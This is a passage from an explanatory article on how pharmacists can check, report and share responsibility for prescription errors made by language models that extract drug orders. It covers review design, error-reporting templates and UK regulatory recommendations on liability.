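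Both versions of the study concern errors in treatment, such as a dose too high for a patient's kidneys. When a model extracts a prescription, the pharmacist's task is different, because the draft they are reading may contain the model's mistake.

### Why a fluent draft is hard to check

No published experiment seems to have measured how often pharmacists approve a language model's incorrect extractions, but related results aren't encouraging. Many of the resident doctors in the Lille study trusted disease names that an AI had invented, and the researcher who tested the phone app for drug interactions accepted Relaxo in place of Rolac.

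A technician's mistake may come with other signs of error, such as a misspelling or a missing unit, but a model writes wrong directions as neatly as right ones. It may even make the parts of a wrong answer consistent with each other, as GPT-4.1 seems to have done when it changed ciprofloxacin to gliclazide. A drug missing from a draft is even harder to notice, because nothing on the screen draws attention to it.

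Errors are also harder to look for when they are rare. If a model gets one prescription in 500 wrong and a pharmacist approves 250 a day, the pharmacist will meet an error about once every two days. Comparing the draft with the original makes no difference to the result for the other 499 prescriptions, so a busy pharmacist can easily get into the habit of skimming.

Alerts in prescribing software cause a similar problem. Ong and colleagues cite research in which doctors overrode as many as 95% of safety alerts. That rate alone doesn't show whether the doctors were careless. If only 50 of 1,000 alerts matter, a doctor who responds perfectly will override 95% of them. A doctor who dismisses 95% at random will have the same override rate but ignore about 48 of the 50 that matter. A hospital therefore needs to review a sample of overridden alerts to check whether doctors were right to dismiss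 them.

A pharmacy can make a draft easier to check by showing the original line beside each extracted medicine. For high-alert drugs, the software could hide the draft until the pharmacist has entered the drug, dose and frequency from the original. This takes longer, but it makes the review an independent double check.

The pharmacy can also plant errors in some drafts and count how many the pharmacists catch, as long as it removes the errors before anyone dispenses the medicine. If pharmacists catch 90 out of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 82% and 95%. Showing the same errors to a second checker would also give an estimate of r.

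### Reporting an error made by a model

A pharmacist who finds a model's error can report it to ISMP and write that a model was involved. Finding all such reports later is harder because the NCC MERP taxonomy dates from 1999, so coders would have to file a language model under a more general heading. Coders also already have trouble assigning causes.

In the UK, staff and patients can report side effects of medicines and faults in medical devices through the Yellow Card scheme, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs. Many clinicians don't know that the scheme already covers medical devices that use AI, according to *AI in healthcare*, law firm Browne Jacobson's summary of evidence that the MHRA gathered from 761 people and organisations. Health technology outlet HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance,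 innovation* (2026) also describes under-reporting and inconsistent reports.

Some tools that handle prescriptions may not count as medical devices. Under MHRA guidance, the current device rules don't cover certain products that only transcribe or summarise consultations for a clinician to review, as HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* explains. If one of these products writes penicillamine instead of penicillin, that is a medication error, but it may not qualify as a device fault. The FDA also takes reports about medicines and devices, but a general-purpose chatbot that a clinic uses to tidy its notes may fit neither category.

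Hospitals already use AI scribes. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body is examining their use, according to *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026).

#### What a useful report would contain

"The AI got the drug wrong" is too vague for anyone to act on. For the hydralazine error, a more useful report would contain:

| Item | Example | Reason to include it |
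|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | the model's exact version and the instructions it received | a supplier can change the model without renaming the product |
| Input | the shortest part of the note that still causes the error, without the patient's details | other people can repeat the test |
| Original output | "hydroxyzine 25 mg", before anyone edited it | it separates the model's error from later changes |
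| Repeated runs | wrong in 3 of 10 | it shows whether the error is consistent |
| Automatic checks | passed the dose-range check | it shows which safeguard needs work |
| Human review | a pharmacist saw the draft but not the original note | it shows whether the reviewer could have caught the error |
| Outcome | near miss | it shows how far the error travelled |

The hospital should keep the full input and output in its own secure records, because removing a patient's details can remove whatever caused the error. Somebody has to run the shortened text through the model before sending it, to confirm that the error still occurs.

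Software can also count the opportunities for error, which voluntary reports don't record. If a system's log contains 50,000 prescriptions and staff report 20 wrong drugs, the error rate is at least 0.04%. Rechecking a random sample would show how much higher the true rate is.

### Who is responsible for the error

Recording who approved a draft can make that person an easy target for blame. Mark DasGupta, director of professional development at the Pharmacists' Defence Association, warned in October 2026 that pharmacists risk becoming "liability sinks" while the regulation of AI is in its infancy (Bone, 2026, *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists’ Defence Association*). A liability sink is a person who takes the blame for a system they had little power to control.

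The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up to advise the government, had addressed the problem a month earlier. Its report of 10 September 2026 recommended a "shared-responsibility model", in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators have distinct duties. The Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and providers to set out who controls which risks. The aim, in a passage that HTN quotes, is that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities".

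The Commission also recognised that clinicians could become liability sinks, and said that professionals should not be held responsible for risks they cannot realistically manage. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal cases, welcomed both points in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*.

How much a pharmacist can realistically check depends on how the software works and how much time there is. A pharmacist who sees the original prescription and has time to read it can reasonably be held responsible for missing a tenfold overdose, but one who receives only the model's summary has nothing to check it against. If the supplier replaces the model and the error rate doubles, the pharmacist may not know that anything has changed, so the supplier has to tell the pharmacy and the pharmacy has to test the new version.

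These recommendations are not yet rules. The government has accepted all 44 and plans to publish a timetable by spring 2027, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). The pharmacy regulator, the General Pharmaceutical Council, has also promised to work with other regulators to develop joint principles on professionals' use of AI, as Bone (2026) reports in *Pharmacy regulator among health bodies committing to joint guidance on AI regulations*. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has published guidance on how its indemnity schemes apply to AI.

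### Which human checks carry over

Of the pharmacist's checks, clinical judgement changes least when a model reads the prescription. Daily methotrexate for arthritis is a dangerous order whether a doctor, a technician or a model produced it. But the pharmacist needs the reason for treatment and the relevant parts of the patient's record to judge an order, and a model that summarises the record may have left those out.

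Pharmacists can also check a model's output against the prescription, provided they see the original text or photograph. A version tidied by the same software isn't enough, because it may contain the same error. Pharmacists also need enough time to compare the two and the authority to reject the model's output.

An independent double check works with a language model only if the second reader works from the original prescription without seeing the model's answer. The model can be one of the two readers, with a person settling any disagreement. A second model is a much less certain replacement for the human reader until someone has measured how often the two models make the same mistake.

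Phoning the prescriber is still the right response to an unclear order, but the pharmacist has to know that the order is unclear. If the output form has no way to mark a doubtful dose, the model may fill in a likely one, and the pharmacist will have no reason to call.
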